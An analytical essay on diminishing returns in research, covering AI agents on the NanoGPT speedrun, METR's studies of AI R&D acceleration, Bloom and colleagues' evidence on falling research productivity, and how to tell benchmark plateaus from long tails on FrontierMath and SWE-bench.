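Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models tried similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated tests that gave borderline results, and they went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. In this contest, how far an agent gets seems to depend largely on whether it can tell a small gain from random variation.

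### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar program for about two days, a project he called autoresearch. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. About 3% of the changes succeeded, and each of those cut the time by about 0.6% on average. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Many adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random starting point.

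Later systems found further improvements on the autoresearch task. *AutoScientists* (2026) assigned three teams of agents to separate areas of the work. Their first improvement reordered two operations, a change that a single agent had not proposed in 100 attempts. In June, Recursive's system beat the best result from a community project that had been running agents on the task. A stalled search may therefore need a wider range of ideas, which may not require a different model.

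*Athanor* (2026) offers similar evidence. For about $12,000, its agents carried out post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Once the agents could run experiments smoothly, their clearest limitation was that their ideas weren't diverse enough.

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on Google's own programs. It repeatedly has Gemini models rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. One result sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, but cut total training time by only 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. That is worth a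 lot of money at Google's scale, but it is a one-time gain.

### Seven series without a clear acceleration

If agents were speeding up this kind of work a great deal, long-running records of software efficiency should show it. In August, METR looked at seven of them in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and found no clear acceleration in any:

| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
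| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier quickly | Latest record cut the time by 23% | The latest record |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | One 0.6% speedup |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | Nothing |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Still active, with no rising trend | Nothing stated |
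| Hutter Prize, compressing a Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 | Nothing |
| Theoretical speed of matrix multiplication | Tiny improvements since 2010 | Nothing |

METR found this puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model, run at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. METR offers four possible explanations for why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery, such as finding software flaws, more than others. People may have spent far more on using AI to find flaws, or language models may be worse at optimisation. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. The fields that seem to be speeding up may also just be those with better records.

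Another reason, suggested by the apple-picking model, is that a few AI improvements of 1% to 3% would hardly show up on a chart of the NanoGPT record, which halved in a little over a year. Some of the series are also poor tests, because Gurobi's figures come out once a year and stop before 2026, and the Hutter Prize had already stalled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found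 most informative.

If agents made one jump and then stalled, we would not expect a doubling to last a year, although frequent new models could produce several jumps in a row. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, unless computing power starts to increase faster.

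### What the model leaves out

In the apple-picking model, agents only replace people, but agents also help people work faster. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that each researcher's output at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In the worked example, if AI doubled people's search rate, it would be worth switching from the agent to people after the agent had found a third of all improvements instead of half. Progress after the switch would be twice as fast, so AI would make the curve permanently steeper as well as causing jumps.

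The model also leaves out unlocking, in which a new idea brings further improvements within reach. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, the agents' record program used Contra-Muon, a method that a human contributor had recently published. Suppose that, at the switching point in the example, a human idea brings 10 of the 40 out-of-reach points within the agent's reach. The agent then becomes twice as productive per dollar as people, and it can find another 12.5 points before it loses its advantage again. People and agents may therefore take turns many times between one AI model and the next.

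Cunningham and Shetty also assume that the chance of finding one improvement doesn't depend on which others have been found, but real searchers learn where to look. Cunningham argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that this learning matters most when the possibilities have a hidden structure. Results in one place then help predict results elsewhere, so a better model needs fewer tests. If the options are independent, intelligence is of little use and progress depends on how many options people can test.

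Some changes to training code affect each other. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the program worse individually but better together. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, removed two features from its own record-setting program after a later change had made them useless. The available improvements therefore depend on what the program already contains, and their number can grow as well as shrink.

Finally, all these contests give the agent a score within minutes or hours, which much AI research doesn't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of some less measurable work, including designing new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent's performance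 in a speedrun may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in research that takes judgement to evaluate.

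## Research effort and results in chips, crops and medicines

Later improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun did not visibly take more labour than earlier ones, but the contest covers only about two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress in chips, crops, medicine and the US economy over several decades. It found that research effort had grown greatly, while progress had mostly stayed steady or slowed.

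### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of "effective researchers". They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of a highly skilled worker. If an industry spends $10 billion on research and such a worker earns $100,000, it has 100,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money buys equipment.

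Under this definition, an idea raises output by a fixed percentage. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep chip density or crop yields growing exponentially forever. Many economic models assume constant research productivity, and Bloom and colleagues wanted to test that assumption.

The 2017 working-paper version gives these figures:

| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
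|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18 | 18 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 52 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 11 | 4 |
| New medicines | 1970–2014 | Number of US approvals | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24 | 25 |
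| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23 | 41 |

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Its growth rate fell by less than half, so most of the 41-fold decline comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort.

The chip figure depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' most conservative estimate, which weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, puts the decline at a factor of 8 instead of 18. Counting only Intel puts it at a factor of 347. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its ratio was bound to look extreme whether or not it got worse at research, a possibility Nintil raises.

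The crop figures count only research on better seeds. If we add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the decline in research productivity for corn shrinks from a factor of 52 to a factor of 12, and research productivity for cotton rises. It still falls for the other three crops, including corn.

Medicine has the least regular record. Research productivity for new drugs had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then more than doubled over the next seven years. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. These measures are rough because counting published trials largely ignores their size and quality.

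### How steady progress hides the decline

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, growing about 35% a year. Transistor counts alone gave no sign of diminishing returns, because the industry kept up the pace by expanding its research effort by about 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues use a number, β, to describe how quickly research gets harder. If A is the level of technology and S is the number of effective researchers, then

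growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S,

where α is a constant. Each doubling of A therefore divides research productivity by 2^β. To keep A growing at a steady rate, effort has to grow β times as fast as A does.

They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy and 7.2 for corn seed research. Each doubling of chip density therefore lowered research productivity by only about 13%, but the total decline was large because density doubled more than twenty times. Doubling corn yields would divide research productivity by almost 150. Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the fields for which they estimated β, even though research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole.

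The equation also implies that if the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the growth rate of chip density after t years would have been 35%/(1 + 0.07t). By 2014 it would have fallen to about 9%, so density would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Over the whole period, density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of about three-million-fold.

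In this model, progress slows under constant effort but never plateaus. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner. If effort had stayed constant, research productivity would have fallen by a factor of four instead of 18, because the industry would have made far fewer improvements.

Across the US economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the productivity slowdown in the years before their paper.

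### Percentages or absolute gains

Critics questioned the definition early on. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark, and the OECD describes the choice of metric as the central issue in the dispute. When productivity is measured in percentage terms, a researcher who adds the same number of bushels per acre every year looks less and less productive, because the same gain is a smaller share of a higher yield.

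Absolute progress per researcher is αA^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. For chips, it rose: an effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. For corn, the bushels per acre that each effective researcher added fell by a factor of 25 to 30. So the objection could reverse the conclusion for chips, but not for corn or the whole economy.

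The objection to measuring progress in percentages doesn't apply to the medical cases, where Bloom and colleagues count approvals and years of life. They accept the general point about wording and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### Why research productivity falls

One explanation is that the selection effect applies to a whole industry, which solves its easier problems first and is left with the harder ones. This fits chips well, since designers are now running into physical limits. It fits medicine less well, because a fixed pool of possible drugs can't explain why research productivity rose after 2007. New methods or a better understanding of disease may have made some of the remaining drugs easier to find.

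The economist Benjamin Jones offered another explanation in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams.

The burden of knowledge is real, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole decline in output per researcher. Suppose longer training cuts a 40-year research career to 30 years, and a project needs three people where one used to be enough. Output per researcher then falls by a factor of four, compared with 18 for chips and 41 for the economy. Specialists might also miss ideas that someone with broader knowledge would have found, but this is hard to measure. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Jones did not link the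 trends in age and team size to economic output in his data.

Larger research efforts may also bring in less talented people. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who show that this can lower average research productivity for a time. Bloom and colleagues had anticipated this objection and divided research spending by a standard wage, which gives less talented researchers less weight because they should earn less. They also tested what happens if researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number yields only about 1.7 times as many ideas. The yearly decline in research productivity for the whole economy then shrinks from 5.3% to 4.1%.

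#### More products

Several economists suggested in the late 1990s that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. The total number of researchers could then rise without changing the number working on each product or their productivity.

Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to test this idea, and found that it does not hold for chips or most of the crops. They also followed 469 companies over three decades, and research productivity rose in only 12% of them. They acknowledge that research on entirely new products could still be as productive as ever if the number of people doing it had stayed constant, but they consider this unlikely in a growing economy.

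A field can keep growing while individual topics within it decline, as economics has. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort about 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic took a growing share of publications, peaked and then declined as newer topics displaced it. The field's total output still grew by 3.2% a year.

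The number of publishing authors grew even faster, by 4.7% a year, so over 70 years the number of papers per author fell by almost two thirds. Aghion and colleagues put this down to authors publishing more of their work in journals outside the sample. Even if they are right, researchers could be publishing papers at a steady rate while producing fewer good ideas.

### Are the ideas still coming?

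Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth without counting ideas, which is the main criticism in recent work. Fort and colleagues counted patents instead. They matched US patents to nearly all private employers and looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

Between 1977 and 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose for all firms taken together but fell for publicly traded companies, the group Bloom and colleagues used for their company data. Even among those companies, the number of highly cited and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end.

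The link between patents and growth was stronger in 2012–2017 than in 1977–1982. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the earlier period and 3.7 points faster in the later one. The part of growth that patents didn't explain declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping competitors out.

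These results contradict Bloom and colleagues less directly than the titles suggest. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to add 10% to its stock, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. If both increases bring the same percentage growth in sales, each new patent adds only a tenth as much growth at the second firm. Bloom and colleagues would count that as falling research productivity, even though patents were no harder to get.

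Fort and colleagues partly address this problem. They acknowledge that more research predicts more patents, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock of patents. They report that the national stock did grow faster over the period, which makes a general shortage of patentable ideas less likely. But patents cover only some ideas, and the standards for granting them can change.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, put more of the blame on competition. Using census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the returns to a firm's own research had risen sharply. But its rivals' research had also become more effective, so its innovations became obsolete about twice as fast. If a firm makes 10 improvements a year and a tenth of its stock becomes obsolete each year, the stock levels off at 100 useful improvements. If a fifth becomes obsolete, it levels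 off at 50, even though the firm's researchers are as productive as before.

An essay in *Asterisk* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. This could explain slow growth in sales or in the whole economy, but it is a poor explanation for chips and corn, because transistors per chip and bushels per acre are physical quantities that don't depend directly on a firm's profits. Ando and colleagues, whose conclusion himaginary (2025) quotes in *研究開発の収益の上昇*, accept that narrow fields such as chips can become "fished out".

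The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Research on a given product often gets harder, and the evidence for this from chips and corn is strong. It is much less certain that the economy as a whole is short of ideas, because changes in competition and in how ideas spread could also have caused the 41-fold decline.

### If AI did the research

AI would weaken the burden-of-knowledge explanation most. Each human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. One model can also combine fields that few people know equally well, as OpenAI's did for the unit distance conjecture. A model still has to learn results that appeared after its training.

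Copies of an AI model would also remove the problem of declining talent, because the last copy is as able as the first. But they could duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Nearly all the models Prime Intellect tested on the speedrun tried similar ideas, and a thousand copies of one model may vary even less.

Easy ideas would still run out, and faster research would use them up sooner. AI may at first find many improvements that are easy for it but hard for people, as it did with neglected Erdős problems. Those will run out too unless better models or new discoveries bring more within reach. Research also cannot remove a physical limit on the size of a transistor.

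If every company uses AI to improve its products, competitors may make each company's innovations obsolete even faster. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research just to protect their market position, and AI would not remove that incentive.

Some work depends on equipment and time as much as on researchers. Fort and colleagues cite recent papers in which a shortage of research equipment makes ideas harder to find, no matter how many people are looking. AI could propose thousands of new corn varieties in a day, but plant breeders would still need fields and growing seasons to test them.

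## How to tell a plateau from a long tail

Two invented pools of 100 problems show how similar a plateau and a long tail can look. In the capped pool, 30 problems have a solve probability of 0.2 and the other 70 have a probability of 0, so the solver can never solve more than 30. In the graded pool, the solve probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.15 and 2.35, so a few problems are easy, most are very hard, and none are impossible. The average solve probability is 0.06 in both pools.

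Suppose the solver attempts every problem the same number of times, including problems it has already solved. On average, we would see this:

| Attempts at each problem | Solved, capped pool | Solved, graded pool | Solved exactly once, capped | Solved exactly once, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 27 | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 61 | 0 | 6 |

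After ten attempts, the capped pool has produced slightly more solutions, but it has almost none left to find. After 20, the totals are level, and they diverge only with more attempts. The graded pool's next 14 or so solutions take about 560 attempts each, and the 16 after that take about 5,600 each.

The last two columns give an earlier warning. The chance of solving a problem exactly once in n attempts, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is n times the chance of first solving it on attempt n, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. So the number of problems solved exactly once, divided by n, estimates how many new solutions the latest round produced. At 20 attempts, this estimate is about 0.1 for the capped pool and 0.5 for the graded one, even though both totals are 30.

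We can try this on the 68 hard Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, Problems 548 and 571, each in exactly one of three attempts. That suggests another round of attempts would yield about two thirds of a new solution on average, or roughly $100,000 per solution if each attempt costs as much as the average failed one. But an estimate based on two conjectures could easily be several times too high or too low, and the 172 failed attempts on the others fit a plateau as well as they fit a long tail.

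### The cases side by side

The campaigns in earlier sections differ in how much they can tell us:

| Case | Pool | Total known? | Failures retried? | What solved the latest or last problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equational laws | Fixed | Yes | Yes, with new methods | Custom constructions |
| Fifth Busy Beaver value | Fixed | Yes | Yes, with new deciders | Individual proofs |
| Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems | Fixed | Yes | Not in that run | Later systems and people |
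| 68 hard Erdős conjectures | Fixed | Yes | Yes, usually about three attempts | Retries, then largely a newer model |
| OpenAI's 4,000 problems | Fixed | Roughly | Not disclosed | For the Riemann hypothesis, a specialist with another lab's model |
| Software flaws | Refilled by new code | No | Yes | AI models, alongside older methods |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Open-ended | No | Yes | New ideas, from people and newer models |
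| Chips, crops and medicines | Open-ended | No | Yes | More researchers and new methods |

Only the equational laws and Busy Beaver campaigns got down to their last few cases. In both, the existing methods had almost stopped working on the remaining cases, such as the final 13 Busy Beaver holdouts, and people finished by inventing new ones. Each campaign as a whole had a long tail, even though the individual methods plateaued along the way.

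In an open-ended search, nobody can say what share remains to be found, so the best available measure is how much effort each new find takes. If new flaws keep being added, they can also hide the exhaustion of old ones. Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study therefore tracked flaws in the original code separately from flaws that programmers added later. Someone could likewise test whether AI is using up the backlog of old bugs by counting only those in code written before 2025.

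### More attempts or bigger attempts

Retrying a failed problem and raising the budget for each attempt test different things. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an example in which a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

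Even after 100 failures, when most people would give up, a bigger budget might help by letting the model check each step and redo the bad ones. If that raised its chance per step from 50% to 80% on a ten-step problem, an attempt would succeed 11% of the time, more than 100 times as often as before. A new model that is slightly more reliable at each step would benefit in the same way, which is one reason it can solve problems that looked hopeless for the old one.

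Raising a model's output limit can seem to help more than it does. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with Epoch AI's usual limit and 29% with ten times that limit, a gain of about 12 problems. But it had hit the original limit on only 3% of the problems, or about nine, so at least some of the gain must have been luck.

OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems is a more dramatic but less controlled case. In August, Noam Brown said the company had solved none of them yet but could use much more computing power (thezvi reproduces his remarks). A month later, the company's multimillion-dollar run settled the Navier–Stokes question. The failures in August therefore gave little indication of what a large budget could do. We can't tell how much the money contributed, because the model and the way the agents worked together may also have changed.

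### A ceiling estimated from repeated runs

The most thorough attempt to find a plateau by repeated runs used the original FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers that a program can check. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the benchmark's 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 85 on average. Two runs together solved 101, four solved 114, eight solved 123, 16 solved 130 and all 32 solved 134, or 46%.

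Each doubling of the number of runs added less to GPT-5's solve rate than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI extrapolated that the rate would level off below 50%. The curve flattens faster than a smooth long tail would. A beta distribution fitted to the totals for one and two runs predicts about 150 solved problems after 32 runs, 16 more than GPT-5 solved.

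The estimated ceiling depends on how the gains are extrapolated. If the gain falls by one point with every doubling, as Epoch AI assumed, only half a point remains. If each gain is about 73% of the last, the average ratio so far, another four points remain and GPT-5 ends up at 50%. If the gain stays at 1.5 points, there is no ceiling short of 100%. Epoch AI acknowledged that it could not rule out very slow, unlimited growth.

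As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. Counting earlier attempts, GPT-5 had now failed each problem 132 times, so we can be fairly confident that its chance of solving a given one is below about 2% per attempt. But ten is a small sample, and the selection excluded 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but other models had solved. Even if a quarter of the 125 had been well within GPT-5's reach, a random ten would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

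Epoch AI then combined all 127 runs it had on file, across every model. Together, the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added one percentage point for what more runs of GPT-5 might find, six for ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, six for all the other models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were valid but out of reach.

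#### What happened next

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five others. That is 128 of 300 problems, or 43%, more than four times the error rate Epoch AI had considered a cautious assumption.

If the private problems had the same error rate, about 166 of the 290 were sound. The models of October 2025 had already solved 165. The near-match is partly a coincidence, because the models may have been marked right on some flawed problems and missed some sound ones. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for them were probably impossible to get right because of errors in the question or the answer key. GPT-5's results on the original FrontierMath were therefore closer to a plateau than anyone knew, and the plateau came largely from flaws in the test.

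Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and that scores rose across the board. Even if Fable 5 solved every problem that had been sound from the start, it must also have solved at least about 75 of the 123 corrected problems to reach that score.

This doesn't refute the 70% ceiling, which applied only to the models of October 2025 and to the questions as they then stood. To test it, someone would have to run those models many more times on the corrected problems. Epoch AI had projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. One did, but on a different version of the test, so we can't say how much of the rise came from better models rather than better questions. The last major score on the old version was GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

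### Auditing the problems

Errors like FrontierMath's are not unusual, so a benchmark should be audited before anyone claims that progress on it has plateaued. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports, and a model passes a task if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests for one task required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

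Without those 82 tasks, 418 remain. A score of 80.9% means about 404 solved tasks. If the flawed tasks had really been impossible, the best models would have had only about 14 solvable tasks left, and the slowdown would have had very little to do with their ability.

But some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's reasoning contained details from the release notes of the software it was fixing, including a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not mention. The solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. Scores therefore depended partly on bad tests and leaked answers, which lowered and raised them for reasons that had little to do with programming skill.

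OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and that experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

If every broken task had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 66% by the engineers'. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Another full audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, which would put the highest possible score between 76% and 85%.

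An audit that covers only failures, as OpenAI's did for SWE-bench Verified, will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. So it can explain a plateau but can't show what the true score should be.

#### Problems that may have no solution

Even a perfect audit can't remove every impossible item from a set of open problems, because nobody knows the answers. The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems require concrete objects, such as a polynomial with a certain symmetry, that a program can check. A problem can be unsolvable because no such object exists or because the smallest one is too large for the program to check. The program can only check a proposed object, so it can't show that none exists.

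When Epoch AI introduced the pilot set in *FrontierMath* in January 2026, it aimed for problems that the contributing mathematician thought at least 80% likely to be solvable. Many contributors who gave figures between 50% and 80% were very unsure of them. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI combined rough guesses about each problem and estimated that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems cannot be solved as posed. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a different fault in two problems, which were removed in July because their checking programs could miss correct solutions.

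The set has about 50 problems, so the estimate implies that between five and 20 are impossible. If AI systems solve 30 and then get stuck, it will be hard to tell whether they have reached their own limit or the remaining problems are impossible. That was not yet an issue in August, when The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that Epoch AI had announced the second solution. Even if 20 problems were impossible, nearly 30 solvable ones were still unsolved.

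Requiring a Lean proof avoids much of this trouble, because a model can score by disproving a false conjecture.

### The next model on the same problems

A new model may score higher by solving problems that earlier models solved only occasionally, or by solving problems that no model had ever solved. Epoch AI proposed tracking these gains separately, because the first kind shows better reliability and the second shows that models can solve a wider range of problems.

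FrontierMath's Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems, shows why this is useful. Models had solved 13 of Tier 4's 48 private problems before GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four of the other 35. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, models had solved 18. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those 18, but only one of the other 30. Ten more runs with a cheaper GPT-5.4 setting solved one more that no model had solved before, bringing the total to 20.

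Flawed problems may explain much of why the whole field seemed to be approaching a plateau, with a new model that could solve nearly everything its predecessors had solved and almost nothing else. Epoch AI's audit corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (two are public). Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 98%. If the flawed problems were mostly among the 28 that no model had solved, they made up about two thirds of that unsolved group.

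A new solution can also come more from finding published work than from greater ability. For the Tier 4 problem that only GPT-5.4 Pro had solved, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI retires problems from its open set when anyone solves them, so that later models can't score by using a published answer.

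Sometimes an existing model can solve a problem it failed at first, so there is no need to wait for the next model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the Open Problems when Epoch AI first tested it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price, the hobbyists from the Erdős site, then got the same model to solve one. Three other models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, could also solve that problem at least some of the time once Epoch AI gave them a suitable set-up. A test with only one set of instructions can therefore make a long tail look like a plateau, because the model might solve more problems with different instructions.

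### One model or the whole field

GPT-5's 32 runs are evidence only about GPT-5. To learn whether AI in general is stuck, we need failures from different kinds of solvers, and current models are more alike than you would expect from how many there are.

To compare models, Epoch AI sorted its 127 runs into six groups, by model or by the project the runs came from. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group did. Litt likewise said in his interview with Epoch AI that the models of early 2026 tended to solve the same benchmark problems.

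This overlap weakens what we can infer from failures. Suppose one in five possible approaches would solve a problem. Four models with unrelated approaches would all fail 41% of the time, but four with nearly the same approach would all fail about 80% of the time, so the fourth failure would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

The exception in Epoch AI's runs was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other group had. It was the only system that could search the web, and Epoch AI thinks that explains the difference. For those 14 problems, the apparent limit shared by several companies' models was probably the lack of web search. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has a similar weakness, because all five models had to work offline and write their proofs in Lean.

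One success is enough to show that a field has not plateaued. Astra may well have plateaued on the conjectures that it repeatedly failed to solve and that others had solved by the end of October, but AI and mathematics as a whole had not.

Showing that the field is stuck takes much more evidence. The problems would have to pass an audit, and then successive models with different tools, expert help and large budgets would all have to fail on them. A list of records isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't show how thoroughly AI systems have searched for improvements. This limits what we can conclude from the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication, one of the series METR followed, which has barely improved since 2010.

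A proof of impossibility can show that no solver relying on the standard axioms of set theory will solve a problem, as it does for S(748) and three of the Erdős problems. For the other 642 Erdős problems that were unresolved in October, anyone can report only which solvers have tried, how often, and how much they spent.

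## What diminishing returns imply for AI capability

AI models can run into diminishing returns on the problems people give them, and AI companies can run into diminishing returns on the research that makes models better. Each is weak evidence of the other, but people easily infer one from the other because in both cases additional effort brings fewer results than earlier effort did.

In the example pool of 100 problems, the success rate fell steeply over ten rounds although the solver never changed. It would have fallen just as steeply whether the next solver was easy or hard to build.

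Most of the unsolved problems aren't obstacles to building better AI, which weakens the link between their difficulty and AI progress. Training a language model doesn't require a theorem about Sidon sets, for example. The NanoGPT speedrun is more relevant because a faster training program can lead to a better agent, whereas proving an Erdős problem doesn't improve the model that found the proof. Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on whether better agents accelerate it more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it.

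### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI can do with a given amount of computing, and let R be research input. Then

rate of increase of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. With λ = 1, this is the equation that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips and crops, and β again describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

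Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

If people do the research and their input stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth speeds up if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

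Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes six months:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less | 15% more |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 24 months |

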